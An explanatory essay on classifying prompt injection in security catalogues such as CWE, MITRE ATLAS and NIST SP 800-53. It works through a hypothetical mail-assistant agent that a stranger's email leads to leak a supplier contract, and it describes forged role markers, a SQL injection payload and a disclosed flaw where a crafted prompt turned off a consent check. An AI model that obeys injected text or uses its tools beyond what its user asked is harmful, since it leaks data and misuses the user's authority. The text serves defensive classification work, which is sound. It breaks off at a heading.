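# Why prompt injection is hard to classify in security control catalogues

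## What security catalogues assume about code and data

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. An attacker writes text that the model will read, and the model follows it as if the developer or the user had written it. The name dates from 2022 and alludes to SQL injection, a much older attack on databases. Prompt injection does not require a conventional bug. Even when every program runs exactly as its developers intended, a sentence in an email can cause the software to send a confidential file outside the company.

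Organisations use public catalogues to keep track of attacks and their defences against them. A catalogue gives each attack, flaw or safeguard a name and a number, so that a vendor and an auditor can be sure they mean the same thing. The entries on injection assume that a system can distinguish the instructions it should carry out from the data it should only process. That assumption was safe for decades, but language models cannot reliably make this distinction, which causes most of the difficulty in classifying prompt injection.

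### Three kinds of catalogue

A *control catalogue* lists safeguards. The main example is *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations*, usually called SP 800-53, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). An organisation selects controls from the catalogue, and an assessor later checks whether it has put them in place. Related controls share a family and a two-letter code. SI-10, for instance, covers input validation and belongs to the System and Information Integrity family. Some controls have numbered additions called enhancements. One of them, SI-10(6), requires organisations to prevent "untrusted data injections".

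A *weakness catalogue* lists types of flaw. The standard one is the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), which the US non-profit MITRE maintains. SQL injection, for example, is CWE-89. When a company discloses a vulnerability in a product, someone attaches the CWE number that best describes its root cause.

MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of the techniques adversaries use to attack AI systems. Its entry AML.T0051, *LLM Prompt Injection*, covers malicious prompts that make a model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions and following the attacker's.

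To classify an attack is to place one event in all of these. The technique records what the attacker did, the weakness records what it was about the product that let this work, and the controls are the safeguards that should have stopped it or limited the damage. The labels have practical consequences because each one comes with advice. The entry for CWE-89 includes a long list of mitigations, and an assessor who chooses that number will go looking for them. If the label fits badly, the remedies probably will too. (Prompt injection has had a CWE number of its own since 2024, MITRE's *CWE-1427*, filed under command injection.)

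### SQL injection and the fix for it

SQL is the language in which most applications talk to their databases. Suppose a company has a web page where employees look up contracts by title, and each employee should see only the contracts he or she owns. The developer builds the query by gluing strings together (the example follows one of MITRE's, with the names changed):

```
"SELECT * FROM contracts WHERE owner = '" + user
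    + "' AND title = '" + input + "'"
```

Here `user` is the name of the logged-in employee and `input` is whatever that employee typed into the search box. An employee with the user name wiley types this:

```
x' OR 'a'='a
```

The database then receives:

```
SELECT * FROM contracts WHERE owner = 'wiley'
    AND title = 'x' OR 'a'='a'
```

The quotation mark after the x closes a string that the developer had opened, so the rest of the input becomes part of the command instead of the title. SQL evaluates AND before OR, and `'a'='a'` is always true, so the whole condition holds for every row in the table and Wiley sees everybody's contracts.

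One could try to filter the input. MITRE points out the trouble with this: a name like O'Reilly contains an apostrophe quite legitimately, and lists of forbidden inputs tend to have holes. The better fix is a parameterised query:

```
SELECT * FROM contracts WHERE owner = ? AND title = ?
```

The application first sends this text, with question marks in place of the values, and the database works out the command from it. The application sends the values separately, into slots that can hold only values. If wiley types the same string as before, the database looks for a contract whose title is literally `x' OR 'a'='a` and finds none. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on application security, says in its *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* that with queries in this style the database "will always distinguish between code and data", whatever the user supplies.

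This is a complete fix for any query that takes only values from outside. It does not depend on recognising an attack, so an attacker gains nothing by rephrasing. A reviewer can confirm it by reading the source code, without running a test attack. Placeholders do not work for table names, column names or sort order, where OWASP recommends redesigning the query or choosing from a fixed list of permitted names. They also do not determine whether wiley should have access to a given contract. Developers still have to use them, and OWASP describes SQL injection vulnerabilities as still very common.

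NIST evidently had this remedy in mind for SI-10(6), whose discussion lists two ways to comply. Parameterised interfaces separate data from code, so that hostile input cannot change the meaning of a command. Output escaping adds agreed characters that determine how the interpreter's parser treats a piece of text. Both assume an interpreter whose formal grammar determines whether a given string is a command.

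### One sequence of tokens

Suppose a company gives its staff a mail assistant. The assistant is an *agent*, meaning a language model connected to tools, and it can read the user's mailbox, search the company's files, and send mail from the user's account. A user asks it to summarise the new messages. In one of them, an outside sender asks the assistant, in ordinary, polite English, to find the company's contract with a certain supplier and forward it to the sender's address.

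To produce the summary, the model needs text from three parties. The developer wrote the *system prompt*, the standing instructions that say what the assistant is for, the user wrote the request, and strangers wrote some of the emails. The software around the model joins all this into one long text, and a tokeniser converts it into a sequence of *tokens*, numbers that stand for words or fragments of words. The model then predicts the next token from the tokens so far, appends it, and repeats. If the output contains a request to use a tool, the software runs the tool and adds the result to the same sequence. Unlike the database, the model never fixes its command before a stranger's email comes in.

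Developers use special markers to show where a system prompt, user message or tool result begins and ends. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes the intended ranking of these roles, in which system prompts outrank user messages and tool output is treated as information rather than as instructions. But the markers are themselves tokens in the sequence. Training determines how much weight a model gives them, and developers train models specifically to rank instructions by role, but no mechanism comparable to a database parser enforces the ranking.

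An attacker might imitate a marker. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) examined forged markers inside tool results. Depending on the operator's tokeniser, a forged marker reaches the model either as the reserved token that genuine markers use or as a string of ordinary word fragments. The logs show identical text either way. Encoding forged markers as fragments is about the nearest thing a language model has to escaping a quotation mark in SQL. On three of the four openly available model families tested, it lowered the success rate of such attacks by 39 to 66 percentage points. On the fourth, the difference was 8 points, because the model recognised the forged turn from its wording. So this kind of escaping helps, sometimes a lot, but it isn't all-or-nothing like the SQL fix.

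It also does nothing about an email that contains no forged markers, like the one in the example. Ye and colleagues tested whether genuine markers settle how a model treats plain text. They took conversations between real users and chatbots, wrapped the users' words in the markers for tool output, and trained a simple classifier on the model's internal activity to measure which role the model assigned to the words. If the markers determined the role, the text should have registered as tool output. In four open models, it registered as user text with a probability of 76 to 88 per cent, and as tool output with a probability of at most 20 per cent. In a further test, the researchers planted commands in web pages in 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak a file. The attempts succeeded 2 per cent of the time when the command registered least as user text, and 70 per cent of the time when it registered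 most. The models were of moderate size (20 to 120 billion parameters), and Ye and colleagues leave larger ones to future work, so the figures are not estimates for the strongest current systems. The results matter for classification because the role a model assigns to text depends partly on how the text sounds, which the attacker controls.

A placeholder like the one in a database query would be hard to build for a language model. The database can treat a title as inert because it only compares it with other titles. The assistant has to understand the email to summarise it, and the request is part of the email's meaning. A correct and useful summary might include the line "An outside sender would like a copy of the supplier contract". The model therefore has to understand the request without acting on it, which requires a judgement about each text. A reviewer cannot verify that judgement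 by inspecting the interface, the way they can verify a placeholder by finding the question mark in a query.

### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaking

The mail assistant's case is *indirect* prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the term for attacks in which the adversary has no access to the application and plants instructions in content that the model is likely to retrieve. The paper demonstrated such attacks against Microsoft's Bing Chat and its own test applications. It also described a case very close to this one, in which personal assistants read emails containing instructions, look up private data and send mail as instructed. OWASP's *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection* has since cited a recorded vulnerability in an email assistant, CVE-2024-5184, that let attackers reach sensitive information through injected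 prompts.

In *direct* injection the attacker is the person typing, such as a customer who tells a support chatbot to disregard its guidelines and query a private database. MITRE ATLAS has a sub-technique for each case, *Direct* and *Indirect*. The distinction matters to an assessor mainly because of who is harmed. A direct injector misuses an account that the organisation issued and can restrict or close. In indirect injection the user is the victim, the logs record every action under the user's own account, and the attacker may have no relationship with the organisation beyond knowing an email address.

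*Jailbreaking* means getting a model to disregard its safety training, typically to produce content its maker has forbidden. Sources disagree about how it relates to prompt injection. OWASP classes jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection. Ye and colleagues treat jailbreaking as the broader notion, and count a jailbreak as prompt injection only if it works by impersonating a more privileged role. For classification, it is more helpful to use "prompt injection" narrowly, for attacks on an application that mixes its own instructions with untrusted text. Under that usage, talking a bare chatbot into writing something forbidden is jailbreaking but not prompt injection. Both are *instruction-level attacks*, which work because a model follows text that an attacker wrote and don't require a flaw in conventional code.

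OWASP's definition is also broad enough to include injections that nobody intended. In one of its scenarios, a company hides an instruction in a job advertisement to identify applications written by AI, and an applicant unaware of the instruction triggers it by using a model to polish a CV. The weakness is the same as in the mail assistant, but the technique catalogue describes what adversaries do, so an unintended injection doesn't fit naturally in it.

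### The confused deputy

If prompt injection is not a kind of SQL injection, what is it? The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, offered an answer in December 2025. Its technical director for platforms research, David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, argued that experienced security staff were drawing the wrong lesson from the resemblance. (The agency withholds most surnames.)

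He argues that prompt injection differs from SQL injection, cross-site scripting and buffer overflow exploits, although each involves a system executing data as an instruction, as when hidden text in a CV tells a recruiter's model to approve the candidate. In the older attacks, the machine treats instructions and data as different things, so a mitigation can enforce the difference. Parameterised queries do this for databases, and some processors do it for programs by tagging regions of memory by purpose. Inside a language model, he says, there is "only ever 'next token'". Detecting injections, training models to prioritise instructions and highlighting what is data are all attempts to add a distinction that the technology lacks. He concludes that prompt injection may never have a fix like the one for SQL injection, and that developers should think of the model as an "inherently confusable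 deputy".

That phrase adapts the title of Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988), which recounts an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Any customer could run the system's compiler and name a file to receive optional debugging output. The compiler also wrote usage statistics to a file in a system directory called SYSX, so the operators gave the compiler permission to write to any file in that directory. The company's billing records were in the same directory. A customer learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the place for debugging output. The customer wasn't allowed to write to the billing file, but the compiler was, and it overwrote the records.

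Hardy argues that no line of the compiler was wrong. The code for debugging output was correct when it was written, and became dangerous only when the operators granted the new permission. The compiler acted with both the customer's authority and its own, and had no way to specify which to use for a given write. Checking for suspicious file names did not help much, since SYSX held other sensitive files and some requests to write there were legitimate. The engineers first added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities, but soon found that some applications needed more than two.

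Hardy came to favour *capabilities* as the remedy. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file. A customer who wanted debugging output would have to pass in a capability for the destination, not just its name. The customer held no capability for the billing file, so the attack could not begin.

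The attack on the mail assistant closely resembles the compiler case. The stranger supplies a description ("the supplier contract") and the assistant supplies the authority to fetch and send the file, just as the customer supplied a file name and the compiler supplied the permission. But the compiler's remedy doesn't work for the assistant. The compiler had separate code for writing statistics and writing debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right capability to each. In the assistant, a single model generates every tool call from everything in the sequence, so there is no line of code where a programmer could specify that a particular search is on the stranger's behalf. The user has legitimately given the assistant the capabilities to search files and send mail, and the stranger's email gets the model to use them.

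Capabilities can still help, and not everyone shares the NCSC's pessimism. Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a post from a company that sells security tools, recommends them as the answer to confusable AI agents. The two positions are closer than they sound, because software outside the model can cap the damage by limiting which capabilities exist when the model reads a stranger's email, but this does not make the model any better at telling whose wishes it is serving. David C himself endorses a rule of this type, under which a model that processes text from some party drops to that party's privileges. Applied strictly, the rule would stop the assistant from searching company files or sending mail after opening a message from outside, which is a good part of what people want a mail assistant for. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away*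 reported that the rule's author conceded it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

The word "inherently" may be too strong. David C's premise concerns current models, and his conclusion is a forecast ("a good chance"). Ye and colleagues leave open whether different designs or training could give models a clean internal separation between roles. Either way, someone assessing a system today should assume that the deputy can be confused, ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker controlled the tools directly, and avoid using a language model where that outcome is intolerable.

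### Were code and data ever separate?

A sceptic can reply that SQL's clean separation of code and data was never typical. Word-processing documents have carried macros, small programs that run when someone opens the file, since the 1990s. In cross-site scripting, an attacker posts a comment containing a script, and other visitors' browsers run it because a web page mixes text and code, as a prompt does. Phishing emails use only prose to get people to transfer money or give up passwords. The catalogues accommodated all of these. NIST has a control, SC-18 on "mobile code", for content that arrives in an email, document or website and then executes. On a generous reading, the stranger's message to the mail assistant is mobile code.

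Web pages also carry code and data in a single stream, so the single stream cannot be the whole explanation. But a browser follows a grammar that provides a way to make any text inert. If the angle bracket that opens a tag is written as a character code, the browser displays it instead of treating it as the start of a tag. Macros are a separate layer, so an administrator can switch them off and people can still read the document. NIST's examples under SC-18 include JavaScript and VBScript, which software can recognise by their form, so it makes sense to block them or require a digital signature. English has no escape character, and a mail assistant reads a message and runs it in the same operation, so preventing it from running the message would also prevent it from reading it.

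Phishing is the closest parallel, because people also have no parser to separate instructions from data. Organisations accept that training staff will reduce successful phishing without ending it, and they limit what one deceived employee can do alone. Much of the sensible advice on prompt injection follows the same approach. However, an employee who gets an odd email asking for a contract can ring the colleague who manages the account, and knows who that colleague is without consulting the email. All the model's information about its present task, including who its user is and what that user wants, arrives in the same sequence as the stranger's message. A developer can add a similar check, such as having ordinary software ask the user before any mail goes to a new address, but then that software, rather than the model, keeps the contract inside the company.

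## Recording the attack and naming the weakness

Suppose the mail assistant does what the stranger asked and sends the supplier contract out of the company. An assessor has to write up the attack so that the vendor knows what to change and the people choosing controls know what they are defending against. The email belongs in the report as evidence, but including it and writing "prompt injection" next to it isn't enough to classify the attack.

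### What the record has to contain

At a minimum, the record should cover who wrote the text, through which channel it reached the model, whose authority the model then used, and what action followed. These facts are recorded in different places. The mail headers identify the sender, as far as they can be trusted, and the application's trace shows that the model read the message while writing a summary. The file store and mail server logs contain only ordinary requests made under the user's account.

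The assessor also needs to find out what the user had asked for. *The Devil is in the Context* (Chang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a document that contains the sentence "Send the completed report to the address below." That sentence is content to summarise if the user asked an agent for a summary, but an instruction to follow if the user wanted the agent to work through the steps in the document. The sender can also matter. An email asking for details of a planned stock market listing may be a normal request from a colleague and an injection from anyone else.

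The mail assistant's user asked for a summary, so the assistant had no reason to act on anything in the stranger's message. If the user had typed "deal with the requests in my inbox", the case would be less clear. Sending the contract would probably still be wrong, but the reason would be the company's disclosure policy, since companies generally don't want contracts sent to strangers. Chang and colleagues make the related point that the user's task and the system's policy limit even a trusted source's authority.

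Classifying a SQL injection also takes more than the attacker's string, which is harmless in a parameterised query. But the query is in the source code, where it stays the same from one user to the next. With an agent, the deciding fact may be what one person typed that morning. Assuming an ordinary company policy, the record for the mail assistant would look like this:

| Fact | Mail assistant |
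|---|---|
| Author of the text | An outside sender with no account at the company |
| Channel | An email that the model read in the user's mailbox |
| User's task | Summarise the new messages |
| Policy | Outside mail is untrusted, and contracts stay inside the company |
| Authority used | The user's access to company files and right to send mail |
| Actions | A file search, then an email with the contract attached |

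### What the attack taxonomies sort by

Several taxonomies offer a vocabulary for such a record, and they disagree about which facts to sort by.

According to the OECD's summary, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks by what the attacker is trying to compromise (privacy, integrity or availability), by what the attacker can do and reach, and by how much the attacker knows about the way the model learns. For generative AI, it covers direct and indirect prompt injection, supply chain attacks, misuse and the security of agents. NIST added an index to this edition so that people could refer to individual attacks precisely. On 9 November 2026, NIST released a draft successor, SP 2400-102, which focuses on attacks on agents and adds a second index for them. The second index makes sense for cases like the mail assistant, where the damage comes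 from tool calls. The comment period runs until 18 December, so the draft's labels may still change.

MITRE ATLAS classifies attacks by *tactics*, the adversary's aims at each stage, and *techniques*, the means of achieving them. It lists prompt injection as a technique, AML.T0051, but an injection can serve several aims, such as getting a first foothold, running a command or planting something in an agent's memory. An assessor who records only the technique number therefore leaves out the adversary's aim. One attack can have several ATLAS labels, which suits an incident with a sequence of steps.

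Researchers proposed three more schemes in 2026. The most restrictive is PIAtlas, from Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, which sorts attacks only by how the attacker built the text. Its six classes correspond to the part of the text that the attacker manipulates to win compliance:

- the instruction itself
- the apparent source, for example through a forged system message
- how legible the text is to inspection
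- the reason given for complying
- the situation, such as a role or fictional world
- the form of the response

The scheme deliberately leaves out delivery and the attacker's goal, which lets an analyst assign a label by reading the text. Damianakis and Psounis had a language model label 8,663 attack texts, and one of them independently labelled 300 of these. The model's and the human's class labels agreed with an F1 score of 0.97, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because there was only one human annotator, this doesn't establish that two people would agree.

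For the mail assistant, though, the PIAtlas label contains almost no information. A plain request falls into the first class, which is also the default for an injection that passes none of the other tests. A colleague's legitimate request in the same words would fall into the same class, so someone must decide that the text is an injection before classifying it with PIAtlas. Damianakis and Psounis also found, in a set of 13 disclosed incidents, that attacks often worked because of how they were delivered. They acknowledge this limit, and they built the scheme mainly to guide automated searches for attacks, which developers could then use to train models against every class.

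McHugh (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Prompt Injection*, treats an injection more like a conventional exploit, with parts that analysts can label separately. There are seven:

- the *carrier*, the innocent-looking content around the instruction
- the *delivery vector*, direct or indirect
- any *concealment*
- a *context-break*, text that pretends the trusted instructions have ended
- *privilege escalation*
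- the *payload*, meaning what the attacker wants done
- the *return channel* by which results reach the attacker

A separate field records whether the attack persists, for example in the agent's memory. McHugh divides privilege escalation into two types. In *alignment bypass*, the attacker talks the model out of a refusal. In *capability abuse*, the agent uses its existing permissions on the attacker's behalf, which is another example of the confused deputy. The distinction matters to an assessor because better refusal training is unlikely to help much with a request that looks like ordinary office work.

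McHugh's record comes closest to the table above, but it has no field for the user's task or for who wrote the text. McHugh also doesn't report testing whether analysts agree on the labels, and expects analysts to differ on where one objective ends and the next begins.

Chang and colleagues classify the injected instruction together with the user's task and the system, using nine dimensions with two values each. Three of the dimensions require knowing the task: whether the injection is on the same topic, whether it changes the agent's actions or only their content, and whether it leaves the original task intact. Others depend on the system, such as whether its policy treats the source as trusted. The researchers applied the scheme to six publicly documented attacks, and no two received the same nine labels.

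One of the dimensions covers persistence across sessions, which is easy to leave out of an incident record. If an instruction injected through an email gets the agent to save a rule in long-term memory, the rule may come back in a later session as trusted guidance. Deleting the email would not end the attack, and a record that lists only "untrusted email" as the channel would be wrong from that session on, because the rule would be coming from memory.

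| Scheme | Sorts by | Label for the mail assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues | Attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge | Indirect prompt injection with a privacy goal |
| MITRE ATLAS | Tactic and technique | AML.T0051, indirect, plus a label for taking the data out |
| Damianakis and Psounis | Construction of the text | Manipulation of the instruction itself |
| McHugh | Components of the exploit | Indirect delivery by email, no concealment or context-break, capability abuse, payload of finding and sending a file, return by email |
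| Chang and colleagues | Instruction, task and system together | Untrusted source, single payload, visible, directly readable, unconditional, no lasting change to the agent, off-topic, changes tool use, leaves the task intact |

These labels are all correct. For an internal record, McHugh's fields plus the user's task and the source's trust status would preserve most of what an assessor needs. The NIST or ATLAS label can be added for reporting to others. But all of these fields and labels describe the attack, and the vendor needs to know what is wrong with the product.

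### CWE-1427, field by field

MITRE defines CWE-1427, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, as a weakness in products that build prompts from outside data in such a way that the model fails to distinguish between "user-supplied inputs and developer provided system directives".

MITRE's definition fits direct injection well. In the mail assistant's case, however, the user's input and the developer's directives were both legitimate, and the attack came from a third party. MITRE does cover such attacks in its longer description, where it warns that external sources such as Wikipedia may contain malicious text. The definition also attributes the fault to how the developer constructed the prompt, which suggests that a better construction would have prevented the attack. Yet MITRE acknowledges in the longer description that there is "often no way for the model to differentiate"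 malicious language from the rest.

The entry is a child of CWE-77, command injection, whose full title refers to "special elements used in a command". Special elements are things like the semicolon that separates two commands in a Unix shell, and neutralising them means making them harmless, for example by escaping or removing them. MITRE explains the placement in one of its examples, where the prompt "effectively acts as a command to the chatbot component". Calling the prompt a command is fair, but the title is still a poor fit because the stranger's email doesn't contain any special elements.

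The only mitigation that MITRE rates as highly effective is sanitising input so that it contains no "intentionally misleading or dangerous characters". The same text appears twice in the list. MITRE rates separating user input from the developer's text when constructing prompts as moderately effective. It gives no rating to training the model to disregard malicious input, fine-tuning it or monitoring its output with a separate component.

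The high rating is hard to defend for an assistant that reads email. The stranger's message contains no dangerous characters and isn't misleading, since it openly asks for something the sender should not have. Some of the other advice is good, such as running each test several times because the model's output varies, and testing again whenever the model changes. But nothing on the list reduces what the model can do with its tools, so an assessor who goes from the CWE number to its mitigations, as people do with CWE-89, will end up with filters and better prompts.

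CWE 5.0 revised the entry's worked examples in October 2026, but the two earlier ones are still instructive. In the first, an application asks a chatbot to explain the difference between two CWE entries, and a user adds a request for a pirate poem to one of the numbers. The fix is to accept only "CWE-" followed by digits. This works completely because the legitimate inputs form a tiny formal language in which no instruction can be written. OWASP's fixed list of permitted column names works for the same reason. Restricting input this way doesn't work for a product whose legitimate input is English.

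In the second example, a joke-telling agent has a secret token in its system prompt, and a user gets the agent to reveal it. MITRE corrected this by adding instructions to refuse such requests, and then described the risk as "significantly mitigated". But the corrected listing also dropped the line containing the token, so the model had nothing left to reveal. MITRE also suggested designing the product so that secrets don't need to be in the prompt. This is much stronger, because it would protect the secrets even if an attacker fully controlled the model's output.

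The entry's mapping note, which explains when to use the number, is more careful than the rest of the entry. MITRE tells analysts to make sure that the problem is improper neutralisation while the product generates the prompt. It adds that the root cause may be a different weakness in cases of jailbreaking or of "generating prompts from third-party sources that should not have been trusted", as may happen in indirect injection. The exception for jailbreaking makes sense because a bare chatbot has no developer prompt whose construction could be at fault. But the note doesn't make clear whether indirect injection, the most worrying form of prompt injection, belongs under the number made for prompt injection, and it doesn't name the alternative.

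The wording about sources that "should not have been trusted" doesn't quite describe the mail assistant either, because the assistant is meant to read mail from strangers. The mistake was to let that mail control the assistant's tools, and a developer could make that mistake while correctly marking every outside message as untrusted.

CWE 5.0 kept the definition, parent and mapping note. CIRCL's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a copy of the entry kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response centre, shows the October text with the status "Incomplete". D3FEND, MITRE's catalogue of defensive techniques, offers assessors little help in finding defences against the weakness. Its page on the weakness, MITRE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, lists no related countermeasures or attack techniques. MITRE labels the page experimental, and the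 missing entries probably mean that nobody has drawn the links yet. They are not evidence that no defence exists.

### How CVE records use the number

Each CVE record covers one vulnerability, and its issuer, often the vendor or a security company, normally chooses the CWE number. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, a page in GCVE's public vulnerability database, listed 19 records under CWE-1427 in mid-October 2026, and a similar page from CIRCL listed 29 in mid-November. That is fast growth from a very small base, two years after MITRE added the entry.

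The number covers very different problems. In OpsTree's REMS, a monitoring product, a logged-in user could get a chat assistant to reveal its system prompt, which the issuer scored at 5.3 out of 10 for severity. In MoviePilot, a media management tool, instructions hidden in web pages or torrent metadata could make the model run operating system commands, and this vulnerability scored 8.7. MITRE describes the consequences of the weakness as "entirely contextual", so the range is not a defect in itself, but it makes the number a poor guide to how urgent a vulnerability is.

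Issuers don't seem to share MITRE's doubts about indirect injection. The security company VulnCheck titled the MoviePilot record "Command Injection" and put it under CWE-1427 alone, although the malicious text came from third parties. It did the same for Context7, a service that supplies documentation to coding agents, where attackers could poison custom instructions that other people's agents read.

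A record from VulDB, another issuer, is closer to the intent of the mapping note. In DeepSeek-Reasonix, a function that finds documents for the program's memory let untrusted text into the prompt. VulDB assigned this flaw CWE-1427 and also CWE-349, *Acceptance of Extraneous Untrusted Data With Trusted Data*. CWE-349 applies when a product accepts untrusted data along with trusted data and treats all of it as trusted. Its definition does not depend on special characters or a grammar, so it describes indirect injection more naturally than command injection does. It does not cover what the product then does with the data.

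Amazon's record for its Strands Agents Tools, in GCVE's list, shows the opposite problem. The tool for running Python code was supposed to ask a human for consent. A crafted prompt could get the agent to call it through a second tool, which passed along a setting that turned off the consent check. Amazon classified the flaw as CWE-1427 and fixed it in version 0.8.5. Prompt injection was one way to exploit the flaw, which was that the caller could disable the consent check. Ordinary code can fix that without making the model any harder to fool. Someone who saw only the CWE number would expect a problem that is much harder to fix.

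Some prompt injections are recorded under other CWE numbers. In GitHub Copilot's CVE-2025-53773, an instruction in a source-code comment could lead to code running on the developer's machine. Microsoft filed it as CWE-77, command injection, although CWE-1427, the entry for prompt injection, had existed for months. MITRE's list of observed examples includes two chains in which prompt injection leads to an older weakness. In one, the attacker makes a service fetch an arbitrary web address (CWE-918). In the other, a library that turns questions into database queries runs the attacker's Python code (CWE-94). An issuer who classifies such a chain by its final weakness will choose the older number. So 29 is only the number of times issuers used the CWE-1427 label, and the number of disclosed prompt injection vulnerabilities is certainly higher.

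### Do the older injection classes suffice?

Microsoft's choice may have been reasonable. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 105 studies, presents prompt injection as a modern form of classical injection. It maps prompt injection to cross-site scripting (CWE-79), SQL injection (CWE-89), code injection (CWE-94) and command injection (CWE-77), with CWE-1427 as the specific entry for language models. It argues that in every case untrusted input enters the system, and the system treats data as instructions.

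Treating prompt injection as a kind of injection has practical advantages. Developers already know that injection means distrusting input, and existing tools and statistics group weaknesses by the established classes. A separate category for every new technology would make the catalogue harder to use. MITRE evidently agrees to some extent, since it made CWE-1427 a child of CWE-77.

Singh and colleagues based their mapping on four criteria: how the attacker's influence enters, how the system processes the input, which security boundary fails, and what results. Prompt injection matches classical injection reasonably well on entry, boundary and result, but not on processing. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that cross-site scripting exploits the syntax of injected code, while prompt injection works through meaning and context. Processing also determines the remedy, because the fixes for SQL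 injection rely on a parser. They therefore recommend new defences for prompt injection, such as marking untrusted text so that the model can treat it differently. They list robust separation of data from instructions as an unresolved problem.

The older classes do fit when an application passes a model's output to a conventional interpreter, for example by inserting generated text into a web page or a database query. The usual weakness numbers and fixes then apply, whether an attacker or the model's own error produced the text. The mail assistant doesn't pass its output to such an interpreter. Its request to send the contract is a well-formed call to a tool it has permission to use, and contains nothing that needs escaping.

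The survey titles this group "Instruction Injection and Confused-Deputy Attacks", but the CWE numbers it gives don't include CWE-441, MITRE's entry for the confused deputy. CWE-441 covers a product that passes on another party's request without preserving where it came from, so that the product appears to be the source. This fits the file store case well, because the store received a search under the user's account with no sign that a stranger had prompted it. The best-known child of CWE-441 is CWE-918, the weakness in MITRE's example of a service fetching arbitrary addresses.

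CWE-441 is an imperfect fit. It suggests a proxy that forwards a message, whereas the assistant reads a message and composes its own request. It is also a *Class*, a more abstract kind of entry than a *Base* like CWE-1427, and MITRE prefers Base entries for root causes because they are specific enough to suggest how to find and prevent a flaw. Still, CWE-441 directs an assessor to the authority behind the action, which the definition of CWE-1427 doesn't mention.

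### What CWE 4.20 and 5.0 change

MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) describes two releases from that year that made the catalogue better at handling cases like this, at least in principle. Version 4.20, released in April, introduced a *view*, which is a selection of entries arranged for a particular purpose. This view covers weaknesses related to AI and machine learning products and includes two new categories. It makes relevant entries easier to find, but version 4.20 added no new weaknesses and didn't change the definition of CWE-1427.

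Version 5.0 of the catalogue, released in October, added a symmetric "Overlaps" relation for the uncommon case where two entries overlap but neither contains the other. Until then, the catalogue had few ways to show that two entries might describe the same flaw from different sides, because most relations express that one entry is more specific than another. MITRE can attach a note to a relation and specify the *dimensions* along which the two entries differ, such as the behaviour or the resource involved.

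CWE-1427 and CWE-441 look like good candidates for a link. They overlap in attacks like the one on the mail assistant but describe different behaviours, since CWE-1427 concerns how a product builds a prompt and CWE-441 concerns how it passes on a request. MITRE doesn't appear to have linked them, as CIRCL's copy of CWE-1427 still relates it only to CWE-77. For now, an assessor who wants to record the overlap has to list both numbers.

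The new release also lets MITRE tag parts of an entry with phases of AI development. In CWE-1427, one way of introducing the weakness, a failure to account for malicious input, is now tagged as part of training. These tags help determine who can act on a finding, because the company that sells a mail assistant often rents its model from another company. Organisations whose software still uses the older data format can adopt the parallel version 4.21, which gives some of the new information only in notes or in reduced form.

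### Two classifications of the mail assistant attack

Both of the following classifications are defensible, and they agree on the technique (AML.T0051, indirect).

The first classification records CWE-1427 as the root cause and adds CWE-349 to show that the text came from an untrusted third party. The attack began when the model treated part of an email as an instruction. If it had not, the user would have received an accurate summary and the contract would have stayed where it was. CWE-1427 is a Base entry and the number people will search for, and issuers already use it for indirect injection. The objections are MITRE's own mapping note and that the developer may have had no better way to construct the prompt. Under this classification, most of the work falls to whoever writes the prompt, filters the input or trains the model.

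The second takes the misuse of authority as the root cause and records CWE-441. On this view, language models are known to be susceptible to instructions in their input, much as staff are known to be susceptible to phishing. The product's flaw is that it let a stranger's text control how the user's permissions were used, with nothing outside the model to stop it. An assessor might prefer CWE-862, *Missing Authorization*, if the assistant sends files to new addresses without a check. Singh and colleagues use that number for "excessive agency", OWASP's term for giving a model more power to act than is safe. A vendor could object that no authorisation was missing, because the user had permission to read the contract and had given the assistant permission to send mail. Each permission was valid on its own, so CWE-441 is probably the better choice.

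The first classification is more practical for a public CVE record because consistent labels make vulnerabilities easier to find and count. In its own assessment, the company should give the second at least as much weight, because a developer can remove a permission or add a check in ordinary code and a reviewer can confirm the change.

If the assistant could only write summaries, a stranger might still get it to misreport a message, and CWE-1427 would apply without CWE-441. The contract left the company because this assistant could also search files and send mail. An assessor who records only CWE-1427 will find nothing about those two tools in its listed mitigations.

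## Reading the controls of NIST SP 800-53 against the attack

An assessor who has assigned a CWE number to the mail assistant attack still has to decide which safeguards the company should have had. SP 800-53 is the natural place to look because US federal agencies have to use it, many other organisations choose to, and its controls range from checking input to logging events. But a company could have most of the relevant controls fully in place and still lose the contract to this attack.

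### How an assessor reads a control

Each control has a short statement of what the organisation or its systems must do, followed by a discussion that NIST offers as guidance. Many statements contain blanks, such as "organization-defined information flow control policies". The organisation fills them in, and the assessor checks the system against those values. NIST also publishes *baselines*, which are selections of controls for systems where a security failure would have a low, moderate or high impact. A control outside the baselines applies to a system only if someone sees a reason to add it.

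This section examines whether each control would stop the contract from leaving the company. It assumes that the company has implemented the control as most assessors would understand it, that the assistant runs under its user's account, and that the model does what the stranger's email asks. Some controls assume that valid input follows a set syntax, so they have nothing to check in an English sentence. Others are satisfied at every step of the attack because the assistant has permission for everything it does. A few could stop the attack, but only if the company supplies its own labels and policy.

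Assuming that the model obeys is pessimistic, since a well-trained model will ignore many such emails. But none of these controls measures how often it ignores them.

### Input validation (SI-10)

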